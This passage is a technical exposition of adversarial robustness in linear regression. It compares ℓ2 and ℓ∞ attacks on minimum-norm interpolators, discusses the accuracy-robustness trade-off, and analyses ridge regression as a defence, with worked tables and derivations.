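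| γ | Standard risk | Squared norm | Bounds, δ = 2 | Normal case, δ = 2 | Normal case, δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 2.11 | 9.6 to 15.7 | 14.4 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 14.0 to 23.8 | 21.8 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 11.0 to 20.8 | 18.8 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 2.91 | 0.31 | 4.2 to 8.0 | 7.2 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 2.99 | 0.03 | 3.1 to 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| Predicting zero | 3.00 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

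At δ = 2, the interpolator with ten features per observation has a much lower adversarial risk than least squares with two observations per feature, although its standard risk is higher. Its adversarial risk is even lower than that of the true coefficients, which is 13.5. Ribeiro and Schön conclude that having more features than observations can make a regression more robust to ℓ2 attacks, because the minimum-norm solution becomes smoother as features are added.

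This gain in robustness is less impressive when compared with a model that always predicts zero. That model's error is 3 even under attack, which is less than any other value in the two δ = 2 columns. The interpolator becomes more robust as γ grows because its coefficients shrink towards zero, which brings it closer to that model.

Substituting the limits into the lower bound shows how general this is. For γ above 1,

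R + δ²‖β‖₂² = r² + σ² + (δ² − 1)r²/γ + (δ² + 1)σ²/(γ − 1).

If δ is at least 1, neither of the last two terms is negative, so the interpolator does worse than predicting zero, whatever the value of γ or the distribution of residuals. With normal features and the values in the table, the best possible coefficients are zero once δ exceeds about 1.02, so δ = 2 is nearly twice the perturbation budget at which a regression stops being useful.

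At δ = 0.5 the inputs are still worth using, but the best choice is a regression with many observations per feature. At γ = 0.1 the adversarial risk is 2.9, slightly below the risk of predicting zero, and with unlimited data it would be 2.6. The interpolator's risk is above 3 in every row. Once γ is above 1, adding features lowers the risk, but only by reversing the increase near the peak.

Ribeiro and Schön compared the bounds with simulated data for r² = 2 and σ² = 1. They fixed the training set size at n = 300, varied the number of features, and repeated each experiment 10 times. The simulated adversarial risks followed the asymptotic bounds closely. Hastie and colleagues had already found good agreement for the standard risk with n = 200, so the limits are useful even with a few hundred observations.

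All of these comparisons keep δ fixed while the inputs become longer. In the simulations with n = 300, δ = 2 is 16% of a typical input's length at γ = 0.5 but less than 4% at γ = 10. If δ grows in proportion to the length of the input, the decline in the parameter norm no longer protects the model.

Correlation between features changes the numbers but not the decline. In a variant by Ribeiro and Schön, every pair of features has correlation ρ and the true coefficients point in a random direction. The squared norm for γ above 1 then tends to

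r²/γ + σ²/((γ − 1)(1 − ρ)).

Correlation between features increases the noise's contribution to the parameter norm, because the features vary less in most directions and fitting the same noise takes larger coefficients. With r² = 4, σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the squared norm at γ = 10 is 0.62, compared with 0.51 without correlation. But the standard risk is lower, at 2.9 instead of 4.7, because the regression learns the part that all features share.

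### A bound for finite samples

The limits describe very large problems. Ribeiro and Schön also give a bound for a particular n and m, under the assumptions that the noise and features have light tails and that rotating the inputs does not change their distribution. They state that constants c and C exist such that, for m > n and every t below √(m/n),

‖β‖₂ ≤ r(1 + t)/√(m/n) + σ(1 + t)/(C√(m/n) − 1)

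with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−ct²n). A large norm thus becomes exponentially unlikely as the sample grows. By comparison, they report that the weaker assumptions of Hastie and colleagues give an error that shrinks only at the rate n^(−1/7).

The proof uses the triangle inequality to bound the norm of β by the length of the projected signal plus the length of the fitted noise. The projected signal has length close to r/√(m/n), by the rule for random subspaces. The fitted noise has length at most the length of ε divided by the smallest singular value of X, which is the length of the shortest combination of the training inputs whose weights have length 1.

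The noise step has a gap because Ribeiro and Schön use a lower limit of the form √n − C(√m + √m) for the smallest singular value. This limit is negative when m > n and C is at least 1, so it doesn't restrict how close to zero the singular value can be. Inverting and squaring it gives a positive number, but not a valid bound. For normal features, a standard result closes the gap by showing that the smallest singular value is at least √m − √n − s with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−s²/2). The bound on the fitted noise is then roughly σ/(√(m/n) − 1), as the theorem claims with C = 1.

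Even then the bound is loose, because it adds the lengths of two nearly perpendicular vectors and assumes that the noise lies in the worst direction. For r² = 2, σ² = 1 and γ = 10, it gives about 0.91 in very large samples, whereas the norm tends to 0.56. The bound is still useful for confirming that the Euclidean norm falls like 1/√m when n is fixed and m is large.

### Attacks on every feature

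The effect of an ℓ∞ attack depends on the ℓ1 norm of the coefficients, which need not fall as features are added. In the earlier example of m features that carry the same information, each with a coefficient of 1/m, the ℓ1 norm stays at 1 as m grows, while the ℓ2 norm, 1/√m, goes to zero.

The general inequality between the norms leaves a wide range of possibilities. For the ℓ∞ adversarial risk it gives

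R + δ²‖β‖₂² ≤ adversarial risk ≤ (√R + δ√m‖β‖₂)².

Ribeiro and Schön simulated this case with n = 100, r² = σ² = 1, δ = 2 and 10 repetitions. Both the ℓ1 norm and the adversarial risk stayed close to their upper bounds. The ℓ1 norm equals its upper bound when all coefficients have the same absolute value, so the result suggests that the interpolator's coefficients are fairly similar in magnitude.

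To explain this, they looked at the projected signal alone. They generated random projections 100 times for each setting and found that the ℓ2 norm of Φβ₀ fell as m grew, while its ℓ1 norm levelled off. They conjectured that

average of ‖Φβ₀‖₁ = c√n‖β₀‖₂

and estimated c at about 0.8. Slides that accompany Ribeiro and Schön show the same levelling off for n = 100, 200, 400 and 800. For true coefficients of length 1, the conjecture puts the plateaus at about 8, 11, 16 and 23. They did prove that ‖Φβ₀‖₁ rarely strays far from its average: the probability of a deviation larger than t√n‖β₀‖₂ falls exponentially in t²n. The value of the average was the missing part.

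### Where the constant comes from

A short calculation suggests that c is √(2/π), or 0.798. When m is much larger than n, the projected signal has length r√(n/m) and points in an almost random direction. The entries of a random vector in many dimensions are close to normal, so each entry of Φβ₀ has a standard deviation of about r√n/m. Its mean absolute value is √(2/π) times as large, the same factor as for normal residuals. Adding up m entries gives

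‖Φβ₀‖₁ ≈ m · √(2/π) · r√n/m = √(2/π) · r√n.

The number of features cancels.

The conjecture cannot hold exactly for every n and m. If m = n, the projection leaves β₀ unchanged, and the ℓ1 norm of a vector of length r can be anything from r to r√n. If n = 1 and m is large, the calculation for a single random direction gives c = 2/π, about 0.64. The constant is therefore an approximation for large n.

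At moderate γ, c also depends on the true coefficients, because part of the projected signal points along β₀. If only one feature matters, c is about 0.56 at γ = 2 and 0.76 at γ = 10. If all features matter equally, the values are 0.83 and 0.80, respectively. If β₀ points in a random direction, c is close to √(2/π) for every γ above 1.

Han and Xu (2023), in *The distribution of Ridgeless least squares interpolators*, prove a result that covers the ℓ1 norm of the full interpolator, including the fitted noise. For isotropic normal features, their theorem means that the fitted coefficients behave like

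β₀/γ + independent normal noise with variance (r²(γ − 1)/γ² + σ²/(γ − 1))/m in each coefficient.

"Behave like" means that any function of the coefficients that changes by no more than the Euclidean distance they move will, with high probability, be close to its average under this simpler description. The ℓ1 norm divided by √m is such a function. The theorem justifies treating the coefficients as nearly normal, but it requires some noise in the outcomes and keeps γ between fixed limits, so it does not directly settle the conjecture, which concerns a projection without noise.

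For large γ, or for true coefficients in a random direction, this description gives

‖β‖₁ ≈ √(2n/π) · √(r² + σ²γ/(γ − 1)).

As features are added, the ℓ1 norm falls and levels off at √(2n(r² + σ²)/π). Noise and signal contribute to this limit in the same way. Ribeiro and Schön assumed that r is sufficiently large compared with σ because their argument allowed for the fitted noise cancelling the signal. This cancellation does not occur when the coefficients are nearly normal.

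The next table illustrates this for n = 100, r² = σ² = 1 and δ = 0.1, with normal features and true coefficients in a random direction. Predicting zero has a risk of 2.

| Features m | ℓ2 norm | ℓ1 norm | Risk under ℓ2 attack | Risk under ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.22 | 13.8 | 2.8 | 7.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.46 | 11.6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.14 | 11.3 | 2.0 | 5.8 |

With 10,000 features, an ℓ2 attack adds almost nothing to the risk, but an adversary who can change every feature by a tenth of a standard deviation nearly triples it. The interpolator is almost useless as a predictor at this point, since its standard risk equals, to three decimals, the risk of predicting zero. Its coefficients have shrunk in the ℓ2 norm, but their ℓ1 norm is still large enough for an adversary to exploit.

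Under the same approximation, the parameter norm relevant to an ℓp attack is proportional to m^(−1/p) for p above 1. It falls as m grows for every finite p, though very slowly when p is large, and does not fall at p = ∞. For an ℓ1 attack, the relevant norm is the largest coefficient, which shrinks almost as fast as 1/m. With n = 100, m = 1,000 and the large budget δ = 2 from the simulations, the adversarial risk is about 2.2 for an ℓ1 attack, 4.9 for an ℓ2 attack and 590 for an ℓ∞ attack. The ℓ∞ risk is so high because the adversary can move every feature by two standard deviations at once.

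The plateau also rises with √n, so when m is much larger than n, quadrupling the number of observations doubles the change in prediction that an ℓ∞ adversary can cause. This happens because the interpolator has more signal and more noise to fit.

### Interpolation and noise

With isotropic features, the minimum-norm interpolator never predicts well when there is noise. Other feature distributions allow benign overfitting, in which a model fits noisy training data exactly and still predicts new cases almost as well as possible. Hao and Zhang (2024) show in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* that the interpolator can then have near-optimal standard risk while its adversarial risk grows without limit. They identify noise in the training data as the decisive factor.

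An approximate calculation shows how fitting noise can raise adversarial risk much more than standard risk. Suppose a few strong features carry the signal, and m weak ones, each with a small variance s, carry none. The weak features add about ms to the squared length of every input, and the interpolator uses them to fit the noise. If the noise has standard deviation σ, this takes coefficients with a squared norm of about nσ²/(ms). Because each weak feature has variance s, these coefficients add only s times their squared norm, or nσ²/m, to the standard risk. With n = 100, m = 10,000 and s = 0.0001, the standard risk rises by 0.01σ², but the squared norm is 100σ². An ℓ2 adversary with a budget of 0.1 can then move every prediction by σ.

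These results concern only the interpolator with the smallest ℓ2 norm, so they leave open whether a different one might avoid the problem. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, study all interpolating methods, including nonlinear ones. They ask how small the worst-case adversarial risk can be, assuming a smooth true function and a fixed number of features. Some interpolators achieve the best possible rate of improvement with more data when there is no attack, but in general none that fit noisy data exactly can do so under attack.

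Their explanation is that a model that exactly fits the training data reproduces the noise at every training input. If one of these inputs lies within the adversary's reach, the adversary can move a new case onto it, making the prediction wrong by the full amount of that noise. With more training data, more such points are within reach, and the largest noise among them tends to be larger. Peng and Yang call this the "curse of sample size". Allowing the model to miss the training outcomes by a large enough margin removes the damage, up to constant factors.

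The two mechanisms differ because a linear model cannot fit the noise at one point without changing its predictions elsewhere, but in both, the harm comes from fitting noise exactly. Peng and Yang cite earlier work by Donhauser and co-workers in which regularised linear regressions had a lower adversarial risk than the minimum-norm interpolator. A positive ridge penalty, for example, reduces both the fitted noise and the norm. Ribeiro and colleagues show that training on perturbed inputs can still produce a minimum-norm interpolator if the perturbations are small enough, so such training does not always prevent the harm.

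## Many weak features that share one signal

With isotropic features and noisy outcomes, the minimum-norm interpolator never predicts well, so its fragility matters little. Accuracy and robustness conflict more sharply when every feature is a noisy copy of the same signal. Each new feature makes the regression more accurate, but it may also give an adversary more influence. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) used a classification example to argue that the two goals can be incompatible. Ribeiro and Schön adapted that example to construct a case in which the standard risk falls to zero while the adversarial risk under an ℓ∞ attack grows without limit.

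### More accurate and more fragile

Let the outcome y be a standard normal variable, and let each of the m features be

xⱼ = (y + uⱼ)/√m

where the uⱼ are independent standard normal noises. (The formula that Ribeiro and Schön print has the scale upside down, so that the features grow with m. The form above is the one that gives their results.) With every coefficient equal to 1/√m, the prediction is

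xᵀβ = (1/m) Σⱼ (y + uⱼ) = y + the average of the m noises.

The average of m independent noises with variance 1 has variance 1/m, so R = 1/m. These coefficients, which Ribeiro and Schön call optimal, are only nearly optimal, because slightly smaller ones, √m/(m + 1), lower the standard risk to 1/(m + 1).

The two norms behave very differently. The squares of the coefficients add up to 1, so the ℓ2 norm is 1 for any m, while the ℓ1 norm is m/√m = √m. The residuals are normal, so the exact formula for the ℓ∞ attack gives

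adversarial risk = 1/m + δ²m + 2δ√(2/π).

The cross term does not depend on m, because the typical residual shrinks as fast as the ℓ1 norm grows. For δ = 0.1, the adversarial risk is 1.17 at m = 100 and about 100 at m = 10,000, whereas predicting zero for every case gives a risk of only 1. Under an ℓ2 attack with the same δ, the risk is small and falls from 0.036 to 0.012 over the same range.

Ribeiro and Schön found the same pattern when they replaced these ideal coefficients with a minimum-norm solution fitted to training data.

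### What a budget of 0.1 allows

Each feature has standard deviation √(2/m), which is 0.14 at m = 100 and 0.014 at m = 10,000. At m = 10,000, a budget of 0.1 lets the adversary move every feature by seven standard deviations. The total shift then has Euclidean length 10, while a typical input has length about 1.4.

Adding δ to every feature gives

xⱼ + δ = (y + δ√m + uⱼ)/√m.

The shifted features are identical to those of a case whose outcome is higher by δ√m. At m = 10,000, the adversary can raise or lower the apparent outcome by 10, which is ten times the standard deviation of y. With the same budget, the adversary could make practically every case look as if its outcome were zero. The features would then contain no information about y, and no method, linear or not, could do better than predicting zero.

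For linear models one can say when this point arrives. The features are interchangeable, so the best coefficients are all equal. If t is a small fraction of the original coefficients, using it instead of zero changes the adversarial risk from 1 to approximately

1 − 2t + 2tδ√m · √(2/π).

This improves on predicting zero only if δ√m is below √(π/2), or about 1.25. For δ = 0.1, predicting zero is therefore the best linear model when there are 158 or more features.

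The result changes if the adversary can move each feature by 0.1 of its standard deviation. Then δ = 0.1√(2/m), and the largest change in the prediction, δ‖β‖₁, is 0.14 for any number of features. The adversarial risk is 0.05 at m = 100 and falls towards 0.02 as m grows, so extra features now help against the ℓ∞ adversary as well.

### Budgets and the scale of the inputs

Rescaling the inputs is equivalent to rescaling δ, so the example can also be read as one where the adversary becomes stronger as m grows, rather than the regression becoming more fragile. Multiplying every feature by √m gives y + uⱼ, with variance 2. The coefficients become 1/m, so their ℓ1 norm is 1 for any m, while the fixed budget of 0.1 becomes 0.1√m.

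An analyst who varies m must therefore choose whether to scale the budget with the input's typical ℓ2 norm or its typical ℓ∞ norm. In the example's original units, the ℓ2 norm stays near 1.4, while the ℓ∞ norm falls roughly like √(log m)/√m. The table gives the adversarial risk under an ℓ∞ attack for both choices and for a budget based on the standard deviation of a single feature.

| Budget δ of the ℓ∞ attack | m = 100 | m = 10,000 | m = 1,000,000 |
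|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, or 7% of the typical ℓ2 norm | 1.17 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 10% of the typical ℓ∞ norm | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| 10% of a feature's standard deviation | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

If the budget is proportional to the ℓ∞ norm, the risk grows only like log m. *Robust Linear Regression* (2023) calls an attack small only if its budget is far below the average norm of an input. The fixed budget is not small in this sense at m = 10,000, because the largest entry of a typical input is about 0.047, less than half of what the adversary can add to every entry.

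In the weak-features example, the ℓ2 attack is harmless and the ℓ∞ attack ruinous only because both adversaries have the same budget δ. If every feature changes by about δ, the ℓp norm of the whole shift is about δm^(1/p). *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) therefore lets the budget grow in proportion to m^(1/p), which is √m for an ℓ2 attack. The ℓ2 adversary in the example would then have a budget of 0.1√m. Because all coefficients are equal, the worst ℓ2 shift would move every feature by 0.1, just as the ℓ∞ shift does.

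Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also correct Goodfellow and colleagues' estimate that an adversary's effect grows in proportion to m. In an untrained neural network, the typical weight shrinks like 1/√m instead of staying fixed, so the effect grows only like √m.

With isotropic features and an adversary's budget that grows like √m, the squared ℓ2 norm of the interpolator, in the rescaled units, tends to n(r² + σ²) instead of zero. This limit increases with n, so more training data lets the adversary do more harm.

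### Several hidden factors

The weak features have a single common source. Ribeiro and Schön extend the example to d hidden factors, which they collect in a vector z of independent standard normal variables:

x = Wz + u, y = θᵀz + ξ

The matrix W determines how strongly each factor affects each feature, θ gives the effect of the factors on the outcome, and u and ξ are independent noise terms. The noise in each feature has variance 1. The columns of W are perpendicular and have squared length m/d, which keeps the ratio of signal to noise in the features constant as m grows. The weak-features example, before the division by √m, is the case with one factor, θ = 1, equal entries in W and no outcome noise.

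The analyst sees only x and y, and for these the model is an ordinary linear regression with

β₀ = Wθ/(1 + m/d) and noise variance σ²_ξ + ‖θ‖₂²/(1 + m/d)

where σ²_ξ is the variance of ξ. The second part of the noise variance is the error from not seeing the factors directly. It falls as m grows, because more noisy measurements locate the same factors more precisely. More features than observations can therefore be an advantage here, which was not so for isotropic features.

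Ribeiro and Schön simulated the minimum-norm solution with 20 factors, 200 training observations, outcome noise of variance 0.1 and δ = 0.1, and repeated each experiment ten times. They divided the inputs by either √m, which keeps their typical ℓ2 norm constant, or √(log m), which keeps their typical ℓ∞ norm constant. Beyond the interpolation peak, the standard risk fell steadily as they added features. The ℓ2 adversarial risk also fell under both scalings, and became lower than it was with fewer features than observations. The ℓ∞ adversarial risk grew linearly with m under the √m scaling but stayed nearly flat under the √(log m) scaling.

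We can check whether interpolation causes the linear growth by calculating the risks for the true coefficients β₀, which involve no fitting. In the next table, we assume that θ has length 1 and that the entries of Wθ are distributed like normal variables. Predicting zero has a risk of 1.1.

| Features m | Standard risk | ℓ2 attack, inputs divided by √m | ℓ2 attack, inputs divided by √(log m) | ℓ∞ attack, inputs divided by √m | ℓ∞ attack, inputs divided by √(log m) |
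|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 24 | 1.3 |
| 2,000 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 260 | 1.6 |
| 20,000 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 2,600 | 1.9 |

The true coefficients show the same pattern as the fitted ones, so neither overfitting nor a shortage of data explains it. With 2,000 features, the ℓ∞ adversary can move each feature by about three times its standard deviation under the √m scaling, and by about a fifth of its standard deviation under the √(log m) scaling.

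The values in the last column are nearly constant but high. Even the adversary with the smaller budget makes the true coefficients predict worse than always predicting zero. Before any rescaling, the ℓ1 norm of the true coefficients tends to √(2d/π) as features are added. This is 3.6 for 20 factors, compared with 1 in the weak-features example. A shift of the same size in every feature can therefore increase the error more when an outcome depends on several factors than when it depends on one. A penalty on the ℓ1 norm can limit this increase, and under the √m scaling it also stops the norm from growing with m.

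### Do accuracy and robustness conflict?

Tsipras and colleagues made their claim about classification. In their example, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y in, say, 95% of cases and −y in the rest. Another m features are weak, each normal with mean sy and variance 1, where s is small. If s is at least 3/√m, the sign of their average equals y more than 99% of the time.

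An ℓ∞ adversary with budget 2s can move the mean of every weak feature from sy to −sy. Each weak feature then looks as though it came from the other class, and the averaging classifier's accuracy falls below 1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without this attack.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can combine the two advantages. The argument compares cases that look alike:

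- An attacked case with label +1 usually has a strong feature that points to +1 and weak features that now point to −1.
- An unaltered case with label −1 looks the same if its strong feature happens to be wrong, which occurs 5% of the time.

A classifier that outputs +1 for such inputs classifies the attacked ones correctly and the unaltered ones incorrectly. The strong feature matches the label 19 times as often as it doesn't, so accuracy under attack is at most 19 times the standard error rate. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy therefore has at most 19% accuracy under attack.

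The proof covers every classifier and assumes that the distribution is fully known, so neither more data nor a more flexible model removes the conflict. Nakkiran's reply, which *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) recounts, attributes the loss of accuracy to a class of models that is too simple. This cannot explain the loss here, though it may in other cases.

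Ribeiro and Schön reply differently, observing that the most extreme results usually come from a mismatch of norms, where an ℓ∞ adversary has a budget proportional to the typical ℓ2 norm of the input. They say this mismatch appears, often implicitly, in influential examples, such as those of Tsipras and colleagues and of Goodfellow and colleagues.

The reply's argument holds for its own regression example, where the ℓ∞ risk stops growing once the budget is scaled to the spread of the features. It is much less convincing for the original example, where the features have variance 1. With m = 10,000 and s = 0.03, the adversary's budget there is 0.06, or 6% of a standard deviation. As m grows, this budget shrinks relative to both the spread of a feature and the typical ℓ∞ norm, yet the attack remains just as effective.

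The two examples differ in how weak the features are. Ribeiro and Schön changed the signal so that the signal-to-noise ratio would not depend on the number of features. As a result, each of their features has a correlation of 0.71 with the outcome and could by itself explain half of the outcome's variance. In the original example, which has 10,000 weak features, each has a correlation of only 0.03 with the label.

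A regression whose features are each only weakly correlated with the target behaves like the original. Suppose xⱼ = sy + uⱼ with s = 3/√m, and let y and the noises be standard normal variables as before. With all coefficients equal to 1/(ms), the standard risk is 1/9 for any m, and the ℓ1 norm is 1/s. An ℓ∞ adversary with budget 2s can change every prediction by 2, which raises the risk from 0.11 to 5.2. With a budget of 0.1 standard deviations of each feature, the adversarial risk is 0.42 at m = 100 and 13 at m = 10,000. So the conflict between low standard risk and low adversarial risk can remain even when the budget is set relative to the scale of the inputs.

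How much an adversary can change the prediction depends on δ relative to s, the amount by which a feature changes when the outcome changes by one unit. For predictions to change one for one with the outcome, the coefficients must add up to 1/s, so their ℓ1 norm is at least 1/s. The adversary can then change the prediction by at least δ/s. Smaller coefficients reduce this change but also capture less of the signal. In Ribeiro and Schön's example, δ/s is δ√m, which grows with m if δ is fixed and stays constant if δ is proportional to the features' standard deviation.

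### Evidence from real data

Tsipras and colleagues examined whether real features are weak in this sense, using a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten fives from sevens and an ℓ∞ budget of one fifth of the range from black to white. By their rough calculation, a pixel helps under attack only if the average of its value times the label is at least as large in magnitude as the budget δ. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels far below this threshold, but training on perturbed images did not.

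The ordinary classifier labeled 98% of the training images correctly without an attack and 14% with one. The classifier trained on perturbed images labeled 94% and 76% correctly. (The printed test results for that classifier cannot be right, because they show higher accuracy under attack than without one.) Ordinary training on only the pixels that correlate best with the label gave a more robust classifier than training on perturbed images did, provided that few enough pixels were used.

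For neural networks, the loss of standard accuracy from adversarial training varied with the dataset and the size of the perturbations. On handwritten digits, Tsipras and colleagues found no loss when they trained a network against changes of up to a tenth of the pixel range. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, training against changes of 8/255 lowered standard accuracy from 92% to 80% and raised accuracy under attack from zero to 42%.

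In linear regression with isotropic normal features, some conflict between accuracy and robustness remains no matter how many features there are. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) contrasts this with a weaker requirement, that a model withstand all but a small fraction of the possible perturbations. Under that requirement, the loss of accuracy approaches zero as the number of features grows.

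The conflict can also disappear for the worst perturbation if the data have enough structure. *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (Javanmard and Mehrabi, 2021) studies classification when a few hidden factors z determine all the features through the weighted sums Wz. It measures structure by the smallest singular value of W, which is the smallest distance Wz can move when z moves by a distance of 1. If this value grows fast enough relative to the adversary's budget, the classifier with the best standard accuracy also becomes the best under attack in the limit of many features. The paper also cites Yang and co-workers, who found that the classes in several image datasets are further apart than the usual budgets, so a classifier can in principle be both accurate and robust.

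This structure does not protect every model. For the same kind of data, Javanmard and Mehrabi also construct a classifier whose error under attack exceeds its ordinary error by a fixed amount, however many features there are.

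## Ridge regression against Euclidean attacks

When accuracy and robustness conflict, the two-sided bound gives a simple rule for how much accuracy to give up. For an ℓ2 attack, the rule is ridge regression with λ = δ². If the analyst knows the standard risk, its solution has at most twice the lowest possible adversarial risk. With a limited training set, the best penalty can be much larger than δ².

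### A penalty from the lower bound

Write A(β) for the adversarial risk and L(β) = R + δ²‖β‖² for its lower bound, so that L(β) ≤ A(β) ≤ 2L(β) for every β. Let β̂ be the coefficients that minimise L and β* those that minimise A. Then

A(β̂) ≤ 2L(β̂) ≤ 2L(β*) ≤ 2A(β*).

The outer steps apply the two sides of the bound, and the middle step holds because β̂ minimizes L. The proof works for any attack norm and any data distribution with finite standard risk. For normal features and noise, the constants in *Precise Accuracy / Robustness Tradeoffs in Regression* (Dohmatob and Scetbon, 2024) reduce the factor from 2 to 1 + √(2/π), or about 1.80.

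For an ℓ2 attack, L is the ridge objective with λ = δ² and the standard risk in place of the training error. The penalty depends only on the attack budget δ, so the analyst can set it without knowing the noise level or the ℓ2 norm of the true coefficients.

### Shrinking the true coefficients

An example with isotropic normal features and no noise shows how good the rule is. Let the true coefficients β₀ have length 1. Among all coefficient vectors of a given length, the one that points along β₀ has the lowest standard risk, so we need only consider β = cβ₀ with c between 0 and 1. The standard risk is then (1 − c)² and the parameter norm is c. With κ = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, the exact formula for normal residuals gives

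adversarial risk = (1 − c)² + δ²c² + 2κδc(1 − c).

Setting the derivative to zero gives

c = (1 − κδ)/(1 + δ² − 2κδ)

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. It reaches 1 at δ = κ and 0 at δ = 1/κ, the threshold of about 1.25 given earlier. The best model is therefore the true one for budgets up to 0.80, a threshold that *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression* also gives, and the zero model from 1.25 upwards. Ridge regression with λ = δ² gives c = 1/(1 + δ²) instead.

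| Budget δ | Best c | Ridge c | Risk of the true coefficients | Lowest possible risk | Risk of ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1.1 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 1.21 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.20 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 1.31 |

Ridge regression shrinks too much under weak attacks and too little under strong ones. In this example, its adversarial risk is never more than 34% above the optimum, well within the guaranteed bound. The gap is widest at attack budgets of about 0.39 and 2.6.

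Shrinking the true coefficients by a small amount t = 1 − c raises the standard risk by only t², which is negligible, and lowers the term δ²c² by about 2δ²t. But the residuals are no longer zero, so the cross term rises from zero to about 2κδt. Shrinking therefore lowers the adversarial risk only if δ is larger than κ, which is why the true coefficients are best for small δ.

### What noise changes

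When the noise has variance σ², even the true coefficients have nonzero residuals. A small shrinkage raises the typical residual only from σ to √(σ² + t²), so the cross term now falls by about 2κδσt because the norm in it gets smaller. The squared-norm term also falls, while the ordinary squared error rises by only about t². Some shrinkage is therefore optimal at every positive budget, however small.

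For σ = 1 and δ = 0.1, the best c is 0.92, while ridge regression with λ = δ² gives 0.99. Their adversarial risks are nearly equal, at 1.162 and 1.168. At δ = 0.5, the best c is 0.52, as found earlier, and ridge gives 0.80, with risks of 1.76 and 1.85.

We can also find the exact penalty. A small increase in R raises the adversarial risk by 1 + κδ‖β‖₂/√R times that increase, because R also enters through the cross term. A small increase in ‖β‖₂² raises it by δ² + κδ√R/‖β‖₂ times the increase. At the optimum the analyst trades one for the other at exactly this rate, so the best coefficients solve a ridge problem with

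λ = (δ² + κδ√R/‖β‖₂) / (1 + κδ‖β‖₂/√R).

R and ‖β‖₂ are evaluated at the solution, which depends on λ, so one has to solve for λ numerically. Javanmard and colleagues derive this equation for isotropic features, and *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression* extends it to correlated ones. The best penalty equals δ² exactly when √R = δ‖β‖₂, meaning the ordinary error is as large as the largest change the adversary can make to the prediction. The best penalty is above δ² when the ordinary error is larger than that change and below δ² when it is smaller.

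### The price of robustness

An analyst may care about both standard and adversarial risk, for instance because attacks are rare. Javanmard and colleagues minimise a weighted sum of the two and vary the weight. For isotropic normal features, every solution is the true coefficient vector scaled down. Plotting the two risks of these solutions against each other gives a curve of optimal trade-offs, where no linear model can lower one risk without raising the other.

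They plot the curve for δ = 0.5 with signal and noise of equal strength, which is the example above with σ = 1. One end point is the true coefficients, with a standard risk of 1.00 and an adversarial risk of 2.05. The other is the most robust model, with risks of 1.23 and 1.76. Ridge regression with λ = δ² lies between them at 1.04 and 1.85. Moving from the true coefficients to the ridge solution raises standard risk by 0.04 and lowers adversarial risk by 0.20. Moving from there to the most robust model raises standard risk by another 0.19 and lowers adversarial risk by only 0.09. The ridge solution may well be the better choice for an analyst who expects a mixture of attacked and ordinary cases.

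Dohmatob and Scetbon ask how much accuracy a model must give up before its adversarial risk can be within a constant factor of the optimum. By their theorem, as much as ridge regression with λ = δ² gives up is always enough. For isotropic features and ℓ2 attacks, this is a share

(δ²/(1 + δ²))²

of the variance of the signal, or 4% at δ = 0.5. The theorem is not very informative here, because up to δ = 1 the true coefficients are also within a constant factor of the optimum. It says more when the features have unequal variances.

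### Directions in which the data hardly vary

With correlated features, *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression* shows that the most robust coefficients are

β = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Σβ₀

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features and I the identity matrix. This is the ridge solution for unlimited data. Along a principal direction of the data with variance s, it keeps the fraction s/(s + λ) of the true coefficient. Directions with much more variance than λ hardly change, and those with much less almost disappear.

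Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances 1 and 0.01, both true coefficients are 1, there is no noise and δ = 0.3. The true coefficients have an adversarial risk of 0.18. Ridge regression with λ = δ² = 0.09 reduces the coefficients to 0.92 and 0.10, and the risk to 0.146. The minimum risk is 0.135, with coefficients of about 0.97 and 0.28. The second feature contributes only 1% of the signal's variance but half of the squared parameter norm, so shrinking its coefficient reduces the norm substantially and adds little prediction error. Shrinkage begins to reduce the adversarial risk at δ = 0.11 here, compared with 0.80 for isotropic features.

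The effect can be much larger with many features. Dohmatob and Scetbon assume that the variance of the k-th principal direction decays as k^(−a), with a above 1, and the squared true coefficient as k^(−b). If b is above 1, the norm of β₀ stays bounded as features are added, and accurate models are also robust against small attacks. If b is at most 1, the norm grows without limit and accurate models are fragile, although robust models exist.

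With 10,000 features, a = 2 and b = 0, the variances are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and every true coefficient is 1. Without noise, an ℓ2 attack with δ = 0.01 gives the true coefficients an adversarial risk of 1.00, while predicting zero has a risk of 1.64. Ridge regression with λ = δ² has an adversarial risk of 0.028, and its standard risk is 0.008, about half a percent of the signal's variance. The attack is under 1% of the length of a typical input, but it raises the true model's risk this much because nearly all of that model's parameter norm lies in directions that barely affect the outcome.

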